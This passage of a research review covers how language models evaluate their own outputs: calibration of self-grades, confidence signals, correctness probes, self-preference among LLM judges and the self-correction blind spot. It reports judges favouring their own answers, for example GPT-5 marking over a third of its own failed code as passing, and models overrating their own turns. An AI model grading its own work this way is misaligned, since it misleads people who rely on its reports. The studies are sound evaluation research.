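Suppose that 60 per cent of single answers are flawless (G), rising to 70 per cent when the model discriminates between two answers (D) and 66 per cent when it uses critiques to choose between them (C). The gaps D − G, C − G and D − C are then 10, 6 and 4 points. D − C measures how much of the model's ability to detect flaws is missing from its critiques. Because the two answers are to the same question, the model gets no credit for merely noticing that the question is hard.

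Discrimination and critiques both generally gave better results than a single answer, except on tasks that the model couldn't do at all. Discrimination did better than critiques on summaries and logic puzzles but worse on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap didn't shrink as the models got larger.

A negative gap is possible because a checker discards the model's false critiques, such as a mistaken guess that a digit is wrong, but nobody checks the discriminator's guesses. A positive gap does not necessarily mean that the model has a hidden critique to extract. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might recognise the style of a careless writer and mark the summary down without having found anything wrong with it.

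### Predicting an outside judge

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* tests how well a model can predict another judge's scores for its own answers. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no training as an assistant. Following a few examples in its prompt, it answered open-ended requests and then gave itself whole-number scores from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scored the same answers without seeing the self-grades. The researchers call the match between the two sets of scores "calibration", and define it as

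agreement = (1 − MAE / 9)^γ

where MAE is the average absolute difference across the five scores. They set γ to 2.

In one published case, the untrained model wrongly described the AK-47 as a "bullpup" rifle, one with the magazine behind the trigger. It graded its own answer 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, while GPT-5.4 gave it 2, 1, 8, 4 and 4. The grades differ by 3.4 points on average, so with the exponent γ set to 2, agreement is (1 − 3.4/9)² = 0.39. The same grades would give 0.62 with γ = 1 and 0.24 with γ = 3, so an agreement value means little unless γ is also reported.

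An exponent above 1 penalizes small errors relatively more, although the researchers chose it to put more pressure on large ones. With γ = 2, increasing the error from zero to one point lowers the reward by 0.21, while increasing it from four points to five lowers the reward by 0.11. The exponent does discourage hedging, which was part of their aim. If the judge is equally likely to give a 2 or an 8 on a single quality, predicting 5 gets a reward of 0.44, while predicting either 2 or 8 gets 0.56 on average.

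Before any training, agreement on three benchmarks of open-ended requests ranged from 0.50 to 0.70, which corresponds to average errors of roughly 2.6 to 1.5 points per score. The researchers describe this as well above random guessing but don't report a figure for guessing. Digits picked at random would score about 0.53 if the judge always gave a 5, and about 0.36 if it always gave an 8. GPT-5.4's average for helpfulness, correctness and coherence was about 5 on the two harder benchmarks, so 0.50 may not be far above chance there.

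A second measure is a little more convincing. GPT-5.4's score was among the model's five most probable digits 67 to 86 per cent of the time, whereas five digits chosen at random would include it 50 per cent of the time. But a model could also beat 50 per cent by favouring the digits that judges use most, without telling its good answers from its bad ones.

### Training the prediction

The researchers' training method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE), alternates between two phases. The first is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer followed by its self-grades, and the reward is

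0.7 × quality + 0.3 × agreement

Quality is GPT-5.4's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. Complexity and verbosity count only towards agreement, since a better answer isn't necessarily longer or more complicated. If the self-grades are missing or unreadable, the reward is −1 however good the answer is.

In the second phase, the researchers took responses saved from the first and replaced the self-grades with GPT-5.4's scores. They trained the model to produce those scores and masked every other token out of the loss, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate its old answers. Because most saved responses had middling scores, they sampled evenly across the five qualities and five score bands so that the model also learned from the extremes.

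Training repeated the two phases 15 times with the same 160 prompts. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt in every round, or about 19,200 in total, so the method took more computation than "160 examples" suggests. The comparison run, which used reinforcement learning alone on about 5,000 prompts, generated roughly four times as many responses. The table gives agreement with GPT-5.4.

| Test set | Untrained | Reinforcement learning alone | SEE |
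|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.609 |
| WildBench | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 |
| HelpSteer2 validation | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.731 |

On the original scale, the average error fell by 0.25 to 0.66 points. Answer quality rose slightly on the first three sets and more clearly on the fourth, from 0.644 to 0.704. Llama-3-8B-Base started lower and also improved, from 0.501 to 0.749 on HelpSteer2.

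Most of the improvement in self-grading came from the second phase. Without the reinforcement learning updates, agreement still reached 0.606 on Arena-Hard and 0.601 on WildBench. Without the mask, agreement dropped to 0.583 and 0.579. Removing either one also made the answers worse.

The researchers conclude that the model already had the ability and that training only elicited it. The small number of prompts is consistent with this, but training also included thousands of GPT-5.4's scores, enough for the model to learn a good deal about how that judge behaves.

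SEE learned more than GPT-5.4's habits. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had no part in training, scored the answers instead, SEE still had the highest agreement on all four test sets. On WildBench, agreement with Sonnet rose from 0.430 to 0.564 and with Gemini from 0.524 to 0.620.

However, a model that predicts the judges' grades perfectly can still be wrong about the quality of an answer. If all three judges give a plausible mistake a high grade, the model will too. No people scored the answers in these tests, and each result comes from a single training run.

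In one published case, the model graded its description of the AK-47 8 for correctness both before training, when the description was wrong, and after training, when it was right and GPT-5.4 gave it a 9. This shows a better answer rather than better self-grading, though the researchers present it as SEE correcting a confident error. A second case is more convincing. Asked why the flashcard program Anki kept crashing, the untrained model gave poor advice and graded its correctness 8, while GPT-5.4 gave it 2. The trained model's advice was mediocre, and it gave itself a 5, close to GPT-5.4's 4.

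Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, ask models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer or how likely they are to get a question right. To correct for chance, the researchers subtract the score of a dummy predictor, based only on how the model usually behaves, from each model's score. If a model changes its answer in 5 per cent of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95 per cent of the time but earns no credit.

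By this stricter standard, current models have some skill but not much. In one case, a short misleading statement changed the answer to a simple maths problem from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts by GPT-5.5 and in all ten by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both had predicted that their answer would stay the same. Reinforcement learning improved this kind of prediction in three families of open models. Zeng and colleagues also tested how well the gains carried over between models, and concluded that the gains don't show privileged access to the model's own workings. SEE may work similarly, by teaching a model how judges tend to rate answers like its own.

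### Choosing among one's own answers

A model that selects from its own work needs to separate drafts of similar quality, and grades that are right on average can still fail to do this. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this with 14 models. Each model sampled several answers to a question, then read them together and chose the one it judged best. The researchers compared the chosen answer's score with that of an answer picked at random from the same set.

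The models gained very little from choosing, and weaker ones often did worse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GSM8K tests school maths and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Model | Test | Random answer (%) | Chosen answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 37.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | GSM8K | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | GSM8K | 92.2 | 92.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | TriviaQA | 67.1 | 69.2 |
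| GPT-4-turbo | GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.3 |

Only two improvements across all the models and tasks were statistically significant, the one for GPT-3.5-turbo and a 3.2-point gain for Llama 2 70B on TriviaQA. Neither putting more examples in the prompt nor asking for reasoning reliably helped.

These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. Jiang and colleagues took "choosing is no better than generating" as their null hypothesis, so a non-significant result means only that they couldn't rule it out. A model that is right 93 per cent of the time also has little room to improve, since most sets will contain only correct answers. The strongest models usually did gain slightly, and all of them are now old.

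Jiang and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with those of Saunders and colleagues, whose models improved their answers by choosing between two. Training is a likely reason, since those models had learned from thousands of human judgements about flaws, while Jiang and colleagues used only prompts.

The choice is probably hard because the model generated the wrong candidates itself, and whatever led it to produce an answer often leads it to rate that answer as plausible too. Jiang and colleagues made the task easier by replacing wrong TriviaQA answers with correct answers to other questions, and wrong maths answers with the same numbers multiplied or divided by 100. Every model then improved on the maths problems, and on TriviaQA the models' choices were clearly more accurate than random picks.

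To improve by training on its own selections, a model has to select answers that are better than its average output. Otherwise, the training mostly reinforces what it already does. This is less of a problem when the model only has to separate its best answers from its worst, which Jiang and colleagues accept is easier than finding the single best one.

*Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later found that small models' stated confidence doesn't make up for a poor choice. Each model wrote two solutions to a problem, chose one and gave its confidence from 0 to 100. A panel of three language models picked the better solution by majority vote. Eleven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters agreed with the panel between 50 and 62 per cent of the time, where random choice would give 50 per cent.

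Woo and colleagues then added two larger models and looked at 17,420 choices in all. On a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence was only 0.005 higher for choices that matched the panel's than for those that didn't. In 21 of 52 combinations of model and test, average confidence was higher for the choices that didn't match.

The panel's preference can be wrong, and if both solutions are correct there may be no good reason to prefer either. But restricting the data to unanimous panels raised the difference in confidence only to 0.008. Even then, 38 per cent of choices with a confidence of 0.9 or more went against the panel.

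A low average calibration error can hide overconfidence in some of a model's choices. JiuZhang3.0-7B had the lowest overall error of six models compared, where calibration means how closely stated confidence matches the rate of agreement with the panel. It gave a confidence of about 50 per cent in just over half of its choices and about 98 per cent in most of the rest. The first group agreed with the panel 49 per cent of the time, which is well calibrated, but the second agreed only 58 per cent of the time.

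### Confidence in a single answer

Results are better when the model judges whether one factual answer is correct. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks the answers, not whether confidence is too high or too low overall.

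Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared three signals on the same 99 general-knowledge questions. The first was the confidence the model stated with its answer. The second was P(True), which they obtained by asking the model to write down a probability in a separate call, whereas Kadavath and colleagues read it from the token probabilities. The third was the share of three further attempts that gave the same answer.

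| Signal | DeepSeek Flash (AUROC) | Claude Sonnet 5 (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more attempts | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Stated confidence took little compute and worked well for both models. P(True) ranked the answers well but was too low for DeepSeek, averaging 0.776 when 91 per cent of its answers were right. Agreement between repeated answers was clearly the weakest signal. All three extra attempts repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

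With so few errors, the figures could easily change in a larger test. The labels also needed correcting, because automatic marking had rejected seven right answers, either over differences such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell" or because the official answer was wrong. Leaving those labels in would have made justified confidence look like overconfidence.

Wording affected the scores as well. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence in two other ways, by paraphrasing the request and by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4 to 9 per cent of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Someone who sends every answer below 0.8 to a human checker would therefore send a somewhat different set of answers depending on the phrasing.

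*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a less accurate signal in an older model, Google's open Gemma 3 27B. The model got 75.5 per cent of 7,227 TriviaQA questions right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74. When shown each answer and asked whether it was correct, the model replied yes for 98 per cent of its right answers, but also for 68 per cent of its wrong ones.

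A "no" from the model is therefore more useful than a "yes". Out of 100 answers, about 75 are right and 25 wrong. The model gives a "yes" to 74 of the right ones and 17 of the wrong ones, so a "yes" raises the chance of being right only from about 76 to 82 per cent, which is a poor reason to skip checking an answer. It gives a "no" to roughly eight wrong answers and one or two right ones, so a "no" is correct about five times out of six and is a good reason to check.

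### What the internal signal measures

Kumaran and colleagues also looked inside the model for the source of its verdict. Among wrong answers, the model's stated confidence helped predict which ones it would later reject (AUROC 0.74), but how probable the answer was when the model wrote it did not (0.48). This suggests that confidence doesn't merely reflect that probability.

A probe trained on the model's activations at the line break just after the answer predicted the verdicts on wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.96. The line break comes before the question about whether the answer is correct, so these activations cannot depend on that question. The model seems to evaluate an answer as soon as it has finished writing it, and its stated confidence reflects only part of that evaluation.

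When researchers scrambled a model's representation of its answer, the model could no longer distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about three quarters of that ability. Removing the line-break activations from an otherwise intact model had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer holds much of the same information.

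The signal also weakly predicts which errors the model can fix. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed on a second attempt, the probe had an AUROC of 0.61 for predicting which changes would succeed. Stated confidence was barely better than chance, at 0.52.

However, the probe is best at predicting the model's verdict on its own answer, and that verdict was wrong for two thirds of the model's errors. An internal signal can therefore predict the verdict very precisely without indicating whether the answer is true.

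Whether a model accepts an answer is hard to separate from whether the answer is correct, because models usually accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model accepts 90 per cent of its correct answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. A probe trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones can then do fairly well by detecting acceptance, and on ordinary data it will appear to detect correctness.

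Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separates the two by concentrating on cases where they conflict. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors. For each question that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, Lu took one answer of each kind and asked the model whether it was correct. Keeping only clear verdicts gives four groups:

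| | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

If each letter stands for the average activation of its group, the effects of belief and correctness are

belief = ½ [(A − B) + (C − D)]

correctness = ½ [(A − C) + (B − D)]

The first comparison is between accepted and rejected answers, holding correctness fixed. The second is between correct and incorrect answers, holding acceptance fixed. Each gives a direction in the model's activations that can be used to score new answers. Scoring groups B and C tests whether a direction tracks truth or belief. One that tracks truth should score B higher, because those answers are correct, while one that tracks belief should score C higher.

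Lu calculated the directions on maths and tested them on films, and vice versa. For all four models, the belief direction ranked wrong answers the model accepted (C) above correct answers it rejected (B) both ways, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction should have ranked B above C, but it tended to do the opposite, with AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.44. Even a direction calculated from correctness labels alone, as researchers usually do, followed the model's belief in all eight tests.

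The belief direction also carried over to two other sets of questions, one on academic subjects and one on common misconceptions. This may help explain why the probe that Gulati and Wunder trained to find maths errors was less accurate on a different dataset. What such a probe learns about correctness may apply only to the kind of question it was trained on, while what it learns about the model's belief carries over.

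Lu's test shows that a correctness probe can succeed on new topics without detecting truth, because the model's beliefs about most answers are correct. The test uses only simple averages, fairly small models and cases chosen because the model gave a clear verdict, so it doesn't rule out that models contain information about correctness beyond their own verdicts.

### Visible quality and conviction

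Self-grades seem to work best for qualities a reader can see in the text. In both the AK-47 and Anki cases, the untrained model's coherence score matched GPT-5.4's exactly, while its correctness scores were 7 and 6 points too high. A reader needs no knowledge of rifles to see whether a sentence about one is clear, but does need it to judge whether "bullpup" is the right word. Two cases can't establish a rule, but we would expect this difference if grading draws on the same knowledge as writing.

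When a model grades its own factual answers, the grade mostly reflects how firmly it recalls them. Shakily recalled answers are wrong more often, so stated confidence can predict accuracy well on general-knowledge questions. But if a model has firmly learned something false, it will probably state it, repeat it when asked again and grade it highly. Asking for the grade in a different way won't help much with such errors, because the model doesn't have the correct fact. Finding them takes a source, a calculation or a judge with different knowledge.

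## How authorship changes the judgement

A model may misjudge its own answer because it lacks the relevant fact or because it wrote the answer.

A model may rate its own answers above other models' answers for three reasons, and its average scores aren't enough to distinguish them. Its answers may be better, in which case the higher rating is correct. It may favour text that resembles its own. Or it may change its verdict because the prompt labels the text as its own or places the text on the model's side of the conversation. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others, so a higher rating for a better answer doesn't count.

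Each explanation needs its own experiment. Researchers control for quality by comparing a model's answer with an equally good or bad one from another model. They test for resemblance by hiding the author and checking whether the judge still favours its own work. They test the effect of labels and placement by keeping the text the same and changing only what the prompt implies about its author.

### Separating bias from poor judgement

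Early studies often counted how many times a judge voted for its own answer, which makes any strong model look biased. Later studies focused on cases where the judge's own answer was worse by some outside standard, such as a wrong maths answer beside a right one. In those cases, a vote for its own answer looked like favouritism.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this still confuses bias with inability. A model that got a problem wrong probably can't judge answers to that problem well either, and might vote for any plausible mistake. Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeps the opposing answer the same. Self-preference is then

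P(votes for its own wrong answer) − P(votes for the other model's wrong answer)

Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer a 40 per cent chance of being the better one, and gives another model's wrong answer 36 per cent. The older method would report all 40 points as unearned credit, while the new one would report only the 4-point difference between the two.

The researchers reran four earlier studies with this control, for a total of 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows how much the outcome varied.

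| Judge | Task | Probability given to its own worse answer (%) | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 32.9 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translation | 42.4 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Academic questions | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 |

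Some judges kept more of their bias than the averages suggest. On maths, the average reduction was 99 per cent, but seven of the 11 judges favoured other models' wrong answers over their own, and each of those counts as a reduction of more than 100 per cent. Qwen2.5 72B kept over a third of its apparent bias, although its maths figure comes from only 20 questions. Larger models tended to keep more, but they also made fewer mistakes to study.

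Two wrong answers can also differ in how convincing they are. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. For open-ended tasks such as translation and summarising, the labels for which response was worse came from language models, so those labels are less certain. Asking the judge to reason before voting didn't reliably help, and it increased self-preference in the Qwen models.

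The uncorrected figures still matter to anyone using self-critique. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers to academic questions a 65 per cent chance of beating the alternative. Removing every trace of authorship would lower this by at most about 23 percentage points, and any further reduction would need a more capable judge.

### Bias when the criteria are objective

A yes-or-no criterion depends less on taste than a score out of ten does, so it might also be less prone to bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with criteria that a program can check. Some were instructions from IFEval, such as using no commas, and others were tests that a piece of code should pass. Twelve models answered the requests and then judged all the answers, without seeing which model had written each one.

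The researchers looked at criteria that an answer had failed, and measured how often a judge wrongly marked them as met. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for models from other families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. These are some of the results for code:

| Judge | Own failures marked as passes (%) | Other families' failures marked as passes (%) | Ratio |
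|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0 | 1.9 | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7 | 16.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8 | 57.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3 | 50.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3 | 7.6 | 0.8 |

Explicit criteria don't remove self-preference. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code overall, yet it passed more than a third of its own failures. On IFEval the self-preference ratios were much smaller, and only two of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1.

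A strong model's mistakes may simply be harder to spot. To check, Pombal and colleagues sorted the code by how difficult all twelve judges had found it. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest. On tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still about 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code. This doesn't quite prove favouritism, because GPT-5 may misread a task the same way when writing the code and when judging it.

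The researchers also tested three properties of the text that might explain the bias:

- **Length.** On code, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own answers and 5.32 for the longest. On medical conversations it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval it showed no steady trend. Long answers are harder to check, which gives bias more room.
- **Familiarity.** A judge may like any text that it finds highly probable, whoever wrote it. If that explained everything, the bias should vanish among texts that the judge finds about equally probable. Among the most probable quarter of texts, the ratio was still 1.48 for code, though only 1.03 for medical conversations. Few of the judges' own answers fell into the other quarters, so the test says little about them.
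- **Self-recognition**, a model's ability to tell that it wrote a text. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that the judges correctly claimed as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. The difference was much smaller on IFEval, 1.16 against 1.09.

Self-recognition best separates the biased cases from the others, which fits a 2024 finding by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that self-recognition and bias are correlated. However, a correlation can't show which one causes the other. For example, a model may identify code as its own because it judges the code to be correct.

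Self-preference was strongest when judges compared two answers directly, perhaps because a rival answer makes their own easier to recognise. This is a trade-off, because pairwise judging can also separate answers that get equal grades. Majority voting reduced self-preference. With one judge from each of five model families, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.2 to 4.2.

Bias also appeared when the criteria were subjective. On a 100-point scale for medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher than its general leniency would predict, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher. The Llama judges did not favour themselves. The standard was a majority vote of five language models, so it may share some of their biases.

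### Changing only the label

Ordinary text always carries some trace of its author's style. To avoid this, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections of story ingredients rather than prose. Each of ten models repeatedly picked 20 ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences about events, characters, settings and style. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

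The models only made selections and wrote nothing, but a simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance.

In the blind test, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Once the researchers allowed for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 points when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given almost everything the same scores.

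Dropping judges after seeing their scores could distort the result, so Chae and colleagues also analysed all ten judges, letting the bias differ from judge to judge. They again found no significant average self-preference. But the judges varied a good deal, so some may still have favoured or marked down their own work.

The second test added authorship labels. For each judge, the researchers matched its own selections with other models' selections that it had rated about equally. The judge then scored every selection both when it was labelled as the judge's own and when it was labelled as another language model's. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label. Actual authorship changed the score by only 0.02 points.

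This table shows how far the labels moved some judges' scores from their blind ratings:

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Six, including Gemini and Kimi, raised scores under the first and lowered them under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them for work labelled as someone else's.

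The label had a less uniform effect on research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 of them, and another model rewrote them all to even out the style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Actual authorship again made no significant difference. It may matter more when the judge sees text in its original style, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that ratings rose most when the judge had actually written the text.

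### Moving an answer to the other side of the conversation

A prompt can signal who wrote an answer without a label. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns marked as the user's or the assistant's, and the assistant's turns are supposed to contain the model's own words. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer in either a user turn or an assistant turn and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

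The models judged every option in a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, so most of the answers they judged were wrong. Six open models were more confident in an answer when it was in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage, and 27 when the models chose from phrases running from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

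The models were overconfident whichever turn the answer appeared in. Their confidence in the four options should have added up to 100 per cent. Depending on the readout, the total averaged between 135 and 243 per cent for answers in the user's turn and between 198 and 315 per cent for answers in the assistant's. The difference between the turns varied widely by model. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B.

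Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, would predict the opposite. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as a sign that it was confident enough to give it. But the wording of the question may also have contributed. In the version that asked for a percentage, "your answer" became "the answer" when the answer's position changed, so both wording and position indicated who had written it.

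The researchers recommend moving an answer into the user's turn before asking for the model's confidence in it. This improved calibration, or how closely confidence matches the rate of being right. When three of four options are wrong, almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration. But calibration also improved on questions without listed options, including school maths. The models became less overconfident, but this doesn't show that they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

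### Errors that models correct only in someone else's text

Which turn a mistake appears in also affects whether a model corrects it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed errors, such as "the answer is 3" in reply to 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If a model corrects the error only when it is in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain its failure to correct the same error in its own reply.

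Tsui's *self-correction blind spot* measures the gap:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

If a model reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the error is the user's and 20 per cent of the time when the error is its own, the blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75 per cent.

The benchmark has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 school maths solutions with an inserted mistake, and 448 harder solutions containing real mistakes by language models. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without built-in reasoning. It was 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

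Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent, which would bring it from 64.5 per cent down to about 7. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from errors in its own turn 11.7 per cent of the time. Adding "Wait" raised that to 86.8 per cent, slightly higher than with reasoning mode on. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

Adding the word "Wait" can't teach a model arithmetic, so the models could already correct these errors, but nothing in the context prompted them to. Text that follows a finished answer usually ends or builds on that answer, while text that follows "Wait" usually reconsiders it. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so reconsidering is always appropriate there, and the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

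The hidden ability also looks much smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent, and may not have known enough to catch the rest. The 64.5 per cent figure comes from planted errors, many of which a model would be unlikely to make, so it isn't an estimate of how many everyday mistakes models would fix if the mistakes were presented as someone else's. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even for planted errors.

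### Possible causes of the blind spot

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. Ordinary chat datasets consist largely of polished answers, and their median example contains none of the words that typically introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76.0 per cent. Over 98 per cent of the examples were not about maths, yet the model improved on maths errors, which suggests that it had learned a general habit of correcting itself.

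Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to fix them. The training did not significantly improve performance, even on simple tasks. Sometimes a model noticed its own error and then repeated it. The models were less able to apply what they had learned to their own errors because these differed from the artificial ones.

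Tsui also compared models' activations when the same error appeared in the model's turn and in the user's turn, and averaged the difference. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, subtracting this difference while the model processed an error in its own turn made it correct the error more often. A random change of the same size generally had little effect. "Wait" barely changed the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

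Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical cause. In their theory, an error disturbs the model's internal state, and the disturbance grows or shrinks as the model continues writing. A number ρ summarises this growth, and the blind spot occurs when ρ is 1 or more. A word such as "Wait" should trigger a correction if its effect on the internal state, on a scale from 0 to 1, is greater than

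(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The formula doesn't help in the range of ρ where the blind spot occurs. Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ = 1.31 for one Llama model, which gives a threshold of −0.13, so any word should work. They acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous in this range, but then explain the success of "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot. The training-data explanation has much better support.

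### Keeping authorship out of a contrastive prompt

The examples in a contrastive prompt should differ in quality, but they can easily end up differing in authorship too. If the good example is labelled as the judge's own and the bad one as another model's, the judge could tell them apart by author without looking at quality. Going by the average in Chae and colleagues' experiment, the labels alone would put two equally good responses 0.43 points apart on a seven-point scale. With scored anchors, the judge might also infer from such labels that its own work usually deserves high marks. None of these studies tested that, but neutral names such as "Response 1" and "Response 2" avoid the risk without any drawback.

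The response to be graded should also appear in the user's turn, and the prompt should call it "the response" instead of "your response". Starting a new conversation removes the earlier turns that show who wrote the response. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing work in a separate session partly for this reason, although it didn't measure whether doing so removes the blind spot.

In a pairwise prompt, the order of the drafts should also change. If a model's own draft always comes first, a preference for the first position will look like self-preference. Pombal and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and counted a comparison as a tie when the winner differed between the two runs.

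These steps hide the author's name but not the style. On a set of medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8 per cent, so hiding the author would have achieved very little. A panel of judges from different model families is a better safeguard when a model's work competes with other models' work. When a model judges two of its own drafts, as it often does in self-critique, a general preference for its own work can't favour either one, provided the prompt doesn't label them differently.

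## When revising after self-critique improves the answer

In the usual loop, a model writes an answer, criticises it, and then tries to write a better one with the request, the first answer and the critique all in its prompt. In the razor problem, a good revision would change the answer from 75 cents to 25. The loop can then repeat, starting from the revision. If the model has no tools, outside feedback or correct answer to go by, the process is called *intrinsic self-correction*.

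The program also needs a rule for when to stop. A fixed number of rounds wastes computation once the answer has settled. Stopping when the model judges its answer correct is only as reliable as that judgement. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested Reflexion, a 2023 method in which the model tries again only if it judges its answer wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged its answers to all 300 maths questions correct, so it never tried again, and nothing in the final answers showed that the loop hadn't run.

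In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used a rule to detect when further revision is pointless. The rule does not judge whether the answer is right. Their models revise by greedy decoding and get the same instructions in every round, so if a revision exactly reproduces the previous text, all later ones will too. On a set of competition maths problems, 49 per cent of first revisions did this.

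### The dispute in 2023

Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023) made the critique-and-revise loop popular. It improved results by about 20 per cent on average across tasks such as writing dialogue replies. However, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Output Critique* that its gains on maths were modest, even with outside signals.

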